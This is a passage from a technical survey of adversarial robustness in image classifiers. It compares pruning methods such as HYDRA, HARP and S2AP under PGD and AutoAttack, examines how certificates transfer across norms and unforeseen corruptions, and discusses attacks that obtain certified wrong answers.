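On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the RS Loss penalty raised verified accuracy from 7.1% to 20.3%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 31.3% to 26.8% and clean accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise primarily to faster verification. Counterexamples show that the true robust accuracy of the network trained with RS Loss was at most 22.7%. The network trained without it quite likely had a higher true robust accuracy, given its 31.3% under PGD. If so, the penalty made the network easier to fool.

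### Later work on pruning for verification

Pruning networks to aid verification predates Li and colleagues' study. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, found that it worked for some combinations of pruning method and verifier. Later researchers have tried to make networks easier to verify while changing their behaviour less.

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, shrink the weights of a trained network one layer at a time. A linear program minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values while keeping every unit on or off as before, and every prediction the same, for a set of validation images. They tested the sparser networks with two verifiers, ERAN and the tighter SafeDeep. For a small MNIST network with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03, the share of images proved robust rose from 22.5% to 75.5% with ERAN and from 41.0% to 79.5% with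 SafeDeep. The gain was 53 points with the looser verifier and 38.5 with the tighter one, so at least part of the gain came from easier verification. Their headline figure of up to 76 times more verified samples matches a case in which the count rose from 1 to 76 out of 200 images.

Chen and colleagues treat deleting a unit as needlessly drastic, since making it linear is enough for verification. They replace unstable and unimportant ReLUs with $az+b$ and train $a$ and $b$. Deletion is the special case in which both are zero. In the two-unit example, replacing the unstable ReLU with its input $x_1-x_2$ gives the margin $2x_2-0.35$. This margin is at least 0.05 in the box, so no split is needed. At $(0.9,\,0.1)$ it is still −0.15, so the network's answer there stays the same, whereas deletion changed it. Starting from adversarially trained networks and using no certified training, they reached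 32.3% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a network of at least 17 million weights.

Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, avoided a weakness of the earlier comparisons by training all their networks to about the same clean accuracy. They used ordinary training to produce ten networks for each pruning level, and gave α,β-CROWN five minutes to verify each of 100 images. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.007, α,β-CROWN proved an average of 54.3 images robust for unpruned networks and 59.7 for networks with 40% of their convolutional weights removed. The standard deviation between networks was about 28 images, so this difference could easily be chance. With 80% of the weights removed, the average dropped to 16.6.

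For networks trained to detect frost in images of Mars's surface, removing 70% of the weights raised the average from 77.3 to 82.1 at the smallest limit. At the two largest limits, no pruned group averaged higher than the unpruned networks. Le and Cao conclude that the best amount of pruning differs greatly between datasets. They report no attack results, so their study doesn't show whether the modest gains made the networks harder to fool.

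A pruned network can also help to prove something about the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) contains a theorem for this purpose. Suppose no class score of the original network differs from the pruned network's by more than $\tau$ anywhere in the allowed set. The correct class can then lose at most $\tau$ and a rival can gain at most $\tau$, so

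$$\text{original margin}\ \ge\ \text{pruned margin}-2\tau.$$

If the verifier proves that the pruned margin is at least 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.2, the original margin is at least 0.1. The developer can then deploy the original network with its accuracy and resistance intact. Proving a small enough $\tau$ over the whole set is difficult, and a heavily pruned and retrained network, like those of Li and colleagues, may differ too much from the original for the proof to be useful.

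## Pruning to keep accuracy under a chosen attack

Many pruning methods aim to preserve accuracy under attack, which is the upper limit on true robust accuracy. They are meant for developers who have trained a network adversarially and must shrink it for a device with little memory, while losing as little resistance as possible. A pruning method that keeps accuracy under attack high may have preserved true robust accuracy, or it may only have increased the share of fragile inputs that the attack misses. Testing with a stronger attack helps distinguish these cases because it finds some of the missed inputs.

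### Learning which weights to keep

Magnitude pruning assumes that the smallest weights matter least. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the robust training loss decide instead. Let $\theta$ be the weights of a trained network and $m$ a mask with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. HYDRA looks for

$$\hat m=\arg\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N,\;\|m\|_0\le k}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta\odot m,\,x,\,y)\big],$$

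where $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones, $k$ is the number of weights to keep and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask entry. The loss $L$ comes from whichever robust training method the developer uses, adversarial or certified.

Nobody can try every mask. There are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ ways to keep 10 weights out of 100. HYDRA therefore gives each weight an importance score and learns the scores by gradient descent:

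1. The scores start out proportional to the weights, rescaled in each layer.
2. At each step, the program keeps the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values, removes the same share from every layer, and computes the robust loss of the pruned network.
3. It then adjusts all the scores, including those of the removed weights, to lower that loss. The weights themselves stay fixed.
4. After 20 epochs the mask is final, and 100 epochs of robust training adjust the surviving weights.

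Suppose a network has a single margin, $4x_1+2x_2+x_3-1.2$, and pruning can keep only two of the three weights. The input is $(0.3,\,0.5,\,0.9)$, and the attacker can change each number by up to 0.2.

| Weights kept | Margin without attack | Margin under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Magnitude pruning keeps the weights 4 and 2. That is also the best choice without an attack, but the attacker can fool the resulting network. Only the mask that deletes the largest weight produces a network the attacker can't fool.

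HYDRA's scores start at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 if we leave out a constant factor. In this example, the loss is the amount by which the margin under attack falls below zero, and the step size is 1. The first mask keeps the weights 4 and 2, and the attack lowers $x_1$ to 0.1 and $x_2$ to 0.3. Each score then rises by its weight times the attacked input, which gives 1.4, 1.1 and 1.15. The next mask keeps the weights 4 and 1, but the attack still succeeds. Another step gives scores of 1.8, 2.1 and 1.85, so the mask now keeps the weights 2 and 1. The loss is then zero, and the scores stop changing.

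The scores' starting values matter a great deal. With 99% of the weights removed from VGG-16, a common 16-layer design, accuracy under PGD was about 36.5% when the scores started at random and 41.7% when they started from the weights. With 90% removed, random starts did worse than plain magnitude pruning.

### HYDRA's results under attack and under proof

Sehwag and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks adversarially with half a million extra images and attacked them at 8/255 using 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. WRN-28-4 is a wide 28-layer network.

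| Weights removed | VGG-16, magnitude | VGG-16, HYDRA | WRN-28-4, magnitude | WRN-28-4, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.9% | 51.9% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 90% | 47.7% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| 95% | 45.2% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 54.2% |
| 99% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 36.1% | 47.3% |

HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning grew with sparsity, but every pruned network here was less accurate under PGD than the dense (unpruned) one. On SVHN, however, removing 90% of the wide network's weights raised its accuracy under PGD from 60.1% to 62.8%.

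They also ran AutoAttack on two of the VGG-16 networks. Accuracy fell from 51.9% under PGD to 48.3% under AutoAttack for the dense network, and from 48.7% to 44.8% for the one with 95% of its weights removed. PGD had missed successful attacks on a similar share of inputs in both networks, so the estimated accuracy lost to pruning hardly changed, from 3.2 points under PGD to 3.5 under AutoAttack.

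The results for provable objectives were mixed. With CROWN-IBP training at 2/255, removing 90% of the weights with HYDRA raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.5% to 47.0% for the larger of two small convolutional networks, and clean accuracy from 58.0% to 59.1%. An appendix gives 46.1% certified accuracy for what appears to be the same setting, so the gain may be smaller. Magnitude pruning did nearly as well, with 46.9%, and HYDRA was clearly better only when 99% of the weights were removed, with 39.4% against 34.6%.

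MixTrain, another certified training method, gave a similar gain at 90% sparsity, from 47.7% to 49.6%. For smoothed VGG-16 classifiers, certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 110/255 fell from 61.1% to 60.7% at 90% sparsity and to 54.4% at 99%. On SVHN, the MixTrain networks at 99% sparsity had clean and certified accuracy of 19.6%, the score from always predicting the most common digit.

In these comparisons, Sehwag and colleagues scored the adversarially trained networks only by attacks and the others only by certificates. Their results, like those of the pruning studies aimed at verification, don't show whether the networks that gained certified accuracy also became harder to fool.

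In another experiment, Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 with ordinary training, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD, and searched for a mask that removed half its weights. Without further training, accuracy under PGD rose to 43.5%. Choosing a mask is therefore a powerful form of training. Like any adversarial training, it may fit the attack that guides it, and here both the search and the evaluation used PGD.

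### What AutoAttack left of the claims

In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023) used an extended version of AutoAttack to test HYDRA and two other methods, ATMC and ADMM. ATMC combines adversarial training, pruning and lower numerical precision in one optimisation problem. ADMM, named after its solver, alternates between training the network adversarially and pulling its weights towards a sparse solution. They tested 12 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The claimed figures come from the original papers or, where those had none, from running the methods' own code.

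| Method and network | Claimed, 90% removed | AutoAttack, 90% removed | Claimed, 95% removed | AutoAttack, 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 43.8% | 38.2% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 42.8% | 35.7% |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 43.6% | 40.5% | 44.0% | 38.2% |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 49.5% | 46.7% | 48.7% | 45.1% |
| HYDRA, WRN-28-4 | 55.2% | 52.8% | 54.2% | 50.9% |

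Eleven of the 12 figures fell, by between 1.2 and 7.1 points. The other rose, which is odd because a stronger attack should not leave more images correctly classified. Its value, 44.07%, can't come from 1,000 images, so it was probably measured on a different set. With only 1,000 images, chance alone can shift a result by up to 3 points, so the smallest drops mean little.

The stronger attack also changed some conclusions. In three of the six rows, the claimed accuracy is higher with 95% of the weights removed than with 90%, which would suggest that more pruning made the network more resistant. Under AutoAttack, the sparser network did worse in every row. The ATMC ResNet-34 with 90% of its weights removed had seemed slightly more resistant than the corresponding ADMM ResNet-18, but it was about 6 points behind under AutoAttack.

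These results don't prove that pruning causes the overestimation. HYDRA's dense VGG-16 also lost accuracy under AutoAttack, by 3.6 points, and Piras and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for the dense versions of the other networks. Because the overestimate varied between networks, from about 1 point to 7, it could change their ranking. That spread is larger than most of the differences that pruning papers report.

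### Images near the decision boundary

Piras and colleagues also examined which images a network misclassifies after pruning. They used a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image, to estimate how far each of 10,000 test images lay from the dense network's decision boundary. Then they compared the dense and pruned networks' predictions on the unaltered images.

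Depending on the network, 3.2% to 6.0% of the test images were classified correctly by the dense version but not the pruned one, and 1.1% to 5.0% by the pruned version only. The images lost to pruning were mostly close to the decision boundary. When a random lost image was compared with a random image that both versions classified correctly, the lost one was closer with a probability of 89% to 96%, depending on the network.

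Their explanation is that pruning moves the boundary only slightly, so only images near it can end up on the wrong side. The same shift would affect accuracy under attack through images whose distance from the boundary is close to the attack's limit. Suppose the attacker is limited to 8/255 and the boundary moves 1/255 closer to every image of a class. The network now misclassifies an image that was 0.5/255 away, but the attacker could already fool the network on that image, so accuracy under attack doesn't change. The network still classifies an image that was 8.5/255 away correctly without an attack, but the attacker can now fool it on that image. Clean accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much resistance the network has lost through pruning.

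### The benchmark

The same group then surveyed the whole field. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, found 26 methods for pruning robust networks, of which only 9 had been tested with AutoAttack, partly because some are older than it. They retrained and pruned networks with the 11 methods whose code they could use, and ran AutoAttack on the full test sets at 8/255. HYDRA had to do without its extra images. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, when the methods remove individual weights:

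| Method | Dense | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| ADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| MAD | 43.50% | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| Magnitude | – | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Magnitude with LAMP | – | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |

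HARP learns importance scores as HYDRA does, and also learns how much to prune from each layer. FlyingBird removes and regrows weights during training, so it has no dense original. Only these two methods kept accuracy above 40% at 99% sparsity on both ResNet18 and VGG16. The figures for MAD may understate its accuracy, because the results Piras and colleagues got were about 5 points below the published ones.

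On ResNet18, no pruned network matched the accuracy of its dense original under AutoAttack. HARP at 99% sparsity had higher clean accuracy than the dense network (83.1% versus 81.3%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 4 points lower. On VGG16, only HYDRA at 90% sparsity improved on its dense original, with 43.8% versus 42.8%. Gains were more common on SVHN, but several methods had trouble training on it at all.

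Piras and colleagues attribute the success of HARP and FlyingBird to their different sparsity in each layer. The last two rows of the table are a fairly clean test of this idea. LAMP is a simple rule that sets each layer's sparsity from the sizes of its weights, with no extra computation. At 99% sparsity, it added 7 points to magnitude pruning, which brought it level with ADMM and well ahead of MAD. Many papers had never compared their elaborate criteria with such a simple baseline.

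PwoA uses no attack in its final training stage, which trains the pruned network to imitate a robust dense one. At 90% sparsity, the pruned network had 45.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as HARP. At 99% sparsity, this fell to 29.0%, although clean accuracy was still 76.3%.

The original papers' PGD figures were up to 6.4 points higher than the benchmark's AutoAttack figures at the same sparsity. Part of that gap may be because the benchmark retrained the networks instead of using the original ones.

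The ranking also depended on the size of the change. Piras and colleagues ran a carefully tuned minimum-norm attack on HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA and plotted accuracy at every $\ell_\infty$ limit. HARP was the most robust against small changes and HYDRA against large ones. FlyingBird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the limit at which nearly everyone trains and tests on CIFAR-10. A developer who expects larger changes would do better with HYDRA, even though it ranks below the other two on ResNet18 at the standard limit. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) describes HYDRA as confined to "pixel-level robustness objectives".

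### Flattening the score landscape

In the three-weight example, the final scores of the weights 4 and 1 were 1.8 and 1.85. A shift of little more than 0.05 would swap them and bring back a mask that the attacker can beat. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to avoid masks that depend on such small differences. Write $m(s)$ for the mask that keeps the $k$ highest scores. Their method looks for scores that give a low robust loss $\hat L$ even after the worst small shift $z$:

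$$\min_s\ \max_z\ \hat L\big(\theta\odot m(s+z)\big),\qquad \|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|\ \text{ in every layer } l.$$

At each step, the program shifts the scores slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, uses it to update the scores, and then removes the shift. The limit on the shift, $\gamma$, was between 0.001 and 0.0075. After pruning, the final training applies a similar temporary shift to the surviving weights.

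S2AP is added to HARP or HYDRA, so each method was compared with and without it. Pruning used ten PGD steps and testing used AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, S2AP raised accuracy in 23 of 24 combinations of method, network and sparsity, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The largest gain, from 50.5% to 51.8%, was for the wide network pruned by HARP to 90% sparsity. The one loss was 0.3 points. Many of the gains are no larger than the variation between training runs, but gains in 23 of 24 combinations are unlikely to be due to chance. These small gains carried over from the attack used in pruning to a stronger one.

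Networks pruned with and without S2AP often differed more before the final training. A VGG-16 pruned by HARP to 99% sparsity had 24.2% robust accuracy without S2AP and 36.4% with it before that training, and 41.4% and 42.0% after it. The final training evidently makes up for most of the robust accuracy lost to a poor mask.

S2AP's results on SVHN were erratic. For the wide network pruned by HYDRA, it raised accuracy by 11 points at 99% sparsity but lowered it by 5 points at 95%. Piras and colleagues also chose the $\gamma$ that gave the highest robust accuracy for each network and dataset, which favours S2AP if they measured that accuracy on the test images.

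Some of the pruned networks beat their dense originals. The wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.1% before pruning to 51.8% afterwards. But this doesn't show that removing weights helped, because the dense network had only 100 epochs of training, while the pruned one had another 120 and a training method known to improve robustness even without pruning.

### Attacks copied from the unpruned network

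O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, turned the usual idea around. Their method removes the weights that contribute most to the network's mistakes under attack. For each weight $\theta_n$ it adds up the gradient of the loss on adversarial examples,

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\frac{\partial L(\theta,x_{\text{adv}},y)}{\partial\theta_n},$$

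and deletes the weights with the highest totals. They applied it to four kinds of network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, then trained the remaining weights for 40 more epochs.

They attacked the pruned networks in two ways, both with ten PGD steps at 8/255. In the copied attack, they made adversarial examples on the unpruned network and tested the pruned one on them. When the pruning method ranked weights across the whole network, accuracy under this attack was never far below clean accuracy, even with 31 of every 32 weights removed. In the direct attack, they made the examples on the pruned network, and no pruning method left enough accuracy to count as a defence.

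Pruning moved the weak points without removing them. The copied attack was also an easy test, because both its adversarial examples and those used to select the weights were made from the training images and the unpruned network. Randomly pruned networks also resisted copied attacks well at low sparsity, so almost any change to the network produces part of the effect. Pruning this way helps only against an attacker who has the original network and can't access the pruned one.

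### When the verdict depends on the norm

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, pruned networks by nine simple methods and attacked each network directly in three norms. For $\ell_2$ they used the Carlini–Wagner attack and for $\ell_\infty$ PGD. The third attack was for $\ell_0$, which counts how many pixels change, however much each one changes. None of the networks had adversarial training. These are the accuracies of a ResNet18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after magnitude pruning across the whole network:

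| Attack | Unpruned | 1/2 removed | 7/8 removed | 15/16 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| $\ell_0$, limit 70 | 47.7% | 48.4% | 38.7% | 25.1% |
| $\ell_2$, limit 15 | 47.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 39.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 0.5/255 | 55.2% | 56.9% | 52.4% | 42.8% |

The $\ell_0$ and $\ell_2$ attacks were equally effective on the unpruned network. Removing seven eighths of the weights raised clean accuracy and barely lowered accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, but it lowered accuracy under the $\ell_0$ attack by 9 points. Testing with only the $\ell_2$ attack would have missed this loss.

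Removing whole filters gave an even sharper contrast. Under the $\ell_2$ attack, some heavily pruned networks did better than the unpruned one, but heavy pruning clearly lowered accuracy under the other two. Merkle and colleagues found this intriguing and called for more research. They used only gradient-based attacks because they assumed that pruning doesn't cause gradient masking. A gain under only one attack is a reason to test that assumption, for example with a random-search attack, which uses no gradients.

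They recommend moderate pruning, which removes half or three quarters of the weights, as a "sweet spot" that can improve both clean accuracy and resistance. The evidence for an improvement is weak, because they tested each ResNet18 on only 256 images. One point of accuracy is fewer than three images, and most of the gains were between 0.4 and 3.4 points. The losses from heavier pruning are much too large to be explained by the small sample.

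## Attacks that the certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees robustness to one set of allowed changes to the input, and little of that guarantee carries over to an attacker who changes the input in a different way. Similarly, some of Merkle and colleagues' pruned networks kept nearly all their accuracy under attacks in one norm but lost much of it under attacks in another.

### What a proof in one norm implies in another

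For a change $\delta$ to an input that consists of $n$ numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The first inequality is why an $\ell_\infty$ certificate also covers $\ell_2$ changes up to the same limit. By the second, a certificate for an $\ell_2$ limit of $\epsilon$ covers $\ell_\infty$ changes up to $\epsilon/\sqrt n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $n=3{,}072$, so $\sqrt n$ is about 55.4. At commonly used limits this gives:

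| Certificate | What it covers in the other norm | Common limit in that norm |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$ up to 0.031 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ up to 2.3/255 | 8/255 |

An $\ell_2$ certificate can also cover $\ell_\infty$ attacks if its radius is large enough. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.74 is enough for an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, because no change within that limit has a greater $\ell_2$ length. Sun and colleagues' method for smoothed classifiers certified 20.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 2, so its certified accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 is at least 20.6%. Networks trained with interval bounds for that limit reach about 35%.

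An $\ell_\infty$ certificate is not a workable way to cover every $\ell_2$ change of up to 0.5, because its radius would also have to be 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker could turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could have such certificates for pictures of two different classes.

Nobody can improve these conversions without knowing more about the network. Suppose a classifier uses only one number in the image, and that number is 0.04 away from the threshold. The classifier withstands every $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255, but an $\ell_2$ change of slightly more than 0.04 to that number fools it. Suppose another classifier adds up all 3,072 numbers, and the image is an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.51 from the threshold. This classifier withstands every $\ell_2$ change of 0.5, but shifting every number by 2.4/255 fools it.

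### Resistance to other norms and to rotation

Real networks fall between these extremes. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) tested certified networks on CIFAR-10 at the limits in the table. The network trained for the $\ell_\infty$ limit had 6.0% certified accuracy at the $\ell_2$ limit, and the one trained for the $\ell_2$ limit had 0% at the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so the networks' actual accuracy against attacks in the other norm may be higher.

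Attacks supply an upper limit. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially against one kind of change and attacked them with others. Besides $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255, they used $\ell_1$ changes, whose size is the sum of the absolute values. Their $\ell_1$ limit of 2000/255 lets an attacker change almost eight numbers by their full range. They also rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. The accuracies on 1,000 test images were as follows, with two of the rotation figures worked out from published averages:

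| Training | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Against $\ell_\infty$ | 71.0% | 16.4% | about 9% |
| Against $\ell_1$ | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Against rotation and shift | 0.0% | – | about 83% |

Training against $\ell_1$ changes also worked well against $\ell_\infty$ changes, but training against $\ell_\infty$ changes helped much less against $\ell_1$ changes. Resistance to $\ell_\infty$ changes hardly helped against rotation, and resistance to rotation didn't help against $\ell_\infty$ changes at all.

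On MNIST, gradient masking made robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks seem to transfer to $\ell_2$ attacks far better than it did. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD, more than the 74.7% of a network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. But an attack that uses no gradients cut the $\ell_\infty$-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%, and all the $\ell_2$ attacks together cut it to 11.3%, close to the 8.5% of an undefended network. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the first layer, where the most important units respond only to pixel values above about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so these units start switched off and their gradients are zero. An $\ell_2$ attack can switch them on, unlike an $\ell_\infty$ attack limited to 0.3, but the zero gradients don't indicate which pixels to change.

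Part of the trade-off may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh analyse a simple task in which the class $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals $y$. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. An $\ell_\infty$ change of $2\eta$ can make all the weak features look like those of the other class, and an $\ell_1$ change of 2 can reverse the strong feature.

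After the $\ell_\infty$ attack, an input of class +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An input of class −1 has exactly the same distribution after the $\ell_1$ attack. No classifier can tell the two apart, so any classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to 100%, and on average it does no better than always giving the same answer. The theorem applies to every classifier, including certified ones, but real images are far more complicated than this task.

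Training against several kinds of change at once helps. When the attacker could choose either an $\ell_\infty$ change or a rotation for each CIFAR-10 image, a network trained on both kept 65.7% accuracy. When the attacker could combine a smaller amount of each, accuracy fell to 56.0%. Jiang and colleagues found a similar benefit for certificates. Training for two norms increased both the share of images certified in both norms and the certified accuracy for rotations, brightness changes and patches, none of which were used in training.

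### Fog, snow and other unforeseen attacks

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one who can make every change the developer planned for and some others. A network's accuracy against this larger set of changes can't exceed its accuracy against the smaller set. Certified accuracy is only a lower limit on accuracy against the smaller set, so it may be higher or lower than accuracy against the larger set. How much robustness carries over has to be measured experimentally.

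Kang and colleagues trained networks against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of increasing size on 100 ImageNet classes. They measured the networks' resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and to six others: $\ell_1$ changes, warping, altered JPEG compression, fog, snow and patterned noise. A score of 100 on an attack means the network did as well as the best networks trained against that attack.

| Size of $\ell_\infty$ changes in training | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ score | Average score on the six other attacks |
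|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to 4/255, the $\ell_\infty$ score and the score on the six attacks rose together, so the gain transferred. From 4/255 to 16/255, the $\ell_\infty$ score rose by 17 points while the six-attack score fell by almost 5. Kang and colleagues conclude that the training had begun to fit $\ell_\infty$ changes and weaken resistance to everything else. Lower accuracy on unaltered images may explain part of the drop, since that accuracy fell by about the same proportion. But it can't explain all of it, because a network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had similar accuracy on unaltered images (76.8%) and scored 50.7 on the six attacks.

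A later version of the benchmark covers all of ImageNet and averages accuracy over eight attacks, most of them new. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) report an average of 1.6% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, 10.0% after $\ell_\infty$ training at 8/255 and 13.9% after $\ell_2$ training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a much bigger network without adversarial training, averaged 19.2%, although its accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255 was 0.0%. A network can therefore have some resistance to unforeseen attacks without resisting small $\ell_\infty$ changes, though resisting them still helps, given how much the ResNet-50 gained from adversarial training.

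All these defended networks were adversarially trained, so the results are only indirect evidence about certified networks. They do show that a large, real gain in robustness under one norm can come with a loss elsewhere.

### Wrong answers with strong certificates

An attacker who isn't bound by the certificate's limit can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made smooth changes to pictures, mostly by lightening or darkening parts of them. The pictures still look natural, but the changes are much larger than the certificate covers. One smoothed ImageNet classifier labeled a black swan as a hook and issued a large certified radius for that label.

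Ghiasi and colleagues compared the average certified radii of original and altered images for smoothed classifiers:

| Data and noise level $\sigma$ | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

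On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger radii than the answers for unaltered images at every noise level. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but on ImageNet it holds only at the lowest noise level, where the difference is very small. To save computation, they tried only ten possible wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

Training for larger radii didn't solve the problem. At $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the SmoothAdv method raised the average radius of original images from 0.47 to 0.60, but altered images still averaged 0.65, the same as before.

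Networks trained with CROWN-IBP were vulnerable too. At 8/255, the larger networks gave a correct and certified answer for 28.8% of original CIFAR-10 images, and a wrong but certified answer for 32.7% of altered images. The result at 2/255 is less clear, because the paper's table implies about half of the altered images got a certified wrong answer, while its text puts the share at roughly 15%.

None of this contradicts the theorems behind the certificates. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" when a picture's value is below 5 and "dog" when it is above 5. A cat picture has the value 3, and its certificate covers changes of up to 1, so every value from 2 to 4 gives "cat". An attacker who moves the value to 8 gets "dog", with a valid certificate that every value from 7 to 9 also gives "dog". The certified radius grows as the attacker moves the value further past 5.

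A deployed system certifies the input it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. Mangal and colleagues prove that if the certifier approves the received input at limit $\epsilon$, and the attacker changed the original by no more than $\epsilon$, then the original would have got the same answer. Ghiasi and colleagues made changes larger than $\epsilon$, so the theorem doesn't apply to their attack. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the shared answer is correct.

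These attacks don't change certified accuracy, because researchers calculate it on unaltered test images whose correct labels they know. But a large certified radius isn't evidence that an individual prediction is correct, and an attacker can fool a system that treats inputs with larger radii as more trustworthy.

*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) adds that certificates can help attackers keep their changes to an input small. A certificate rules out adversarial examples in a region around the input, so an attacker can skip that region when searching. An attack that used certificates found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

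### Corrupted images

Images can also change in unforeseen ways without an attacker. Mao and colleagues tested the networks in CTBench on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption, none of which the networks had seen in training. They divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones.

Certified training often improved this ratio compared with ordinary training. It helped most clearly on images reduced to their edges, while adversarial training did better on images with an added stripe. Both made the network worse on images with altered brightness. Certified training generally either helped a lot or did considerable harm, depending on the corruption. It usually failed where adversarial training also failed to help, so Mao and colleagues suggested that resistance to some corruptions conflicts with resistance to small worst-case changes.

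Networks with higher certified accuracy weren't reliably better on corrupted images. The size of the perturbations used in training also made little difference, with a few exceptions. A developer who switches from ordinary to certified training may therefore gain some resistance to corruption, but choosing the certified method with the best score is unlikely to add more.

Mao and colleagues report consistent results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy needs more careful interpretation there. Their IBP network for perturbations up to 8/255 classified 48.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 91.3% for ordinary training. If corruption cut these accuracies to 44% and 73%, the IBP network would have the better ratio, 0.91 against 0.80, but would still make about twice as many mistakes.

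### The case for norm-based certificates

Mangal and colleagues defend certificates for norm-bounded changes despite knowing these criticisms. They argue mainly that such certificates are a minimum requirement. If noise that people can't see can change a network's answer, the network is unfit for security-critical use, even if it handles fog well. The noise carries no meaning, so a network that reacts to it must be identifying a panda, for example, by something other than the features that make it one. On this view, ConvNeXt-V2-large is insecure despite its score of 19.2% against unforeseen attacks.

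They also argue that there is no good alternative to a norm. Ideally, a certificate would cover every change that preserves a picture's meaning, but nobody can define that set mathematically. A second network could judge whether two pictures have the same meaning, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless. A norm is crude, but anyone can check whether a change is within the limit.

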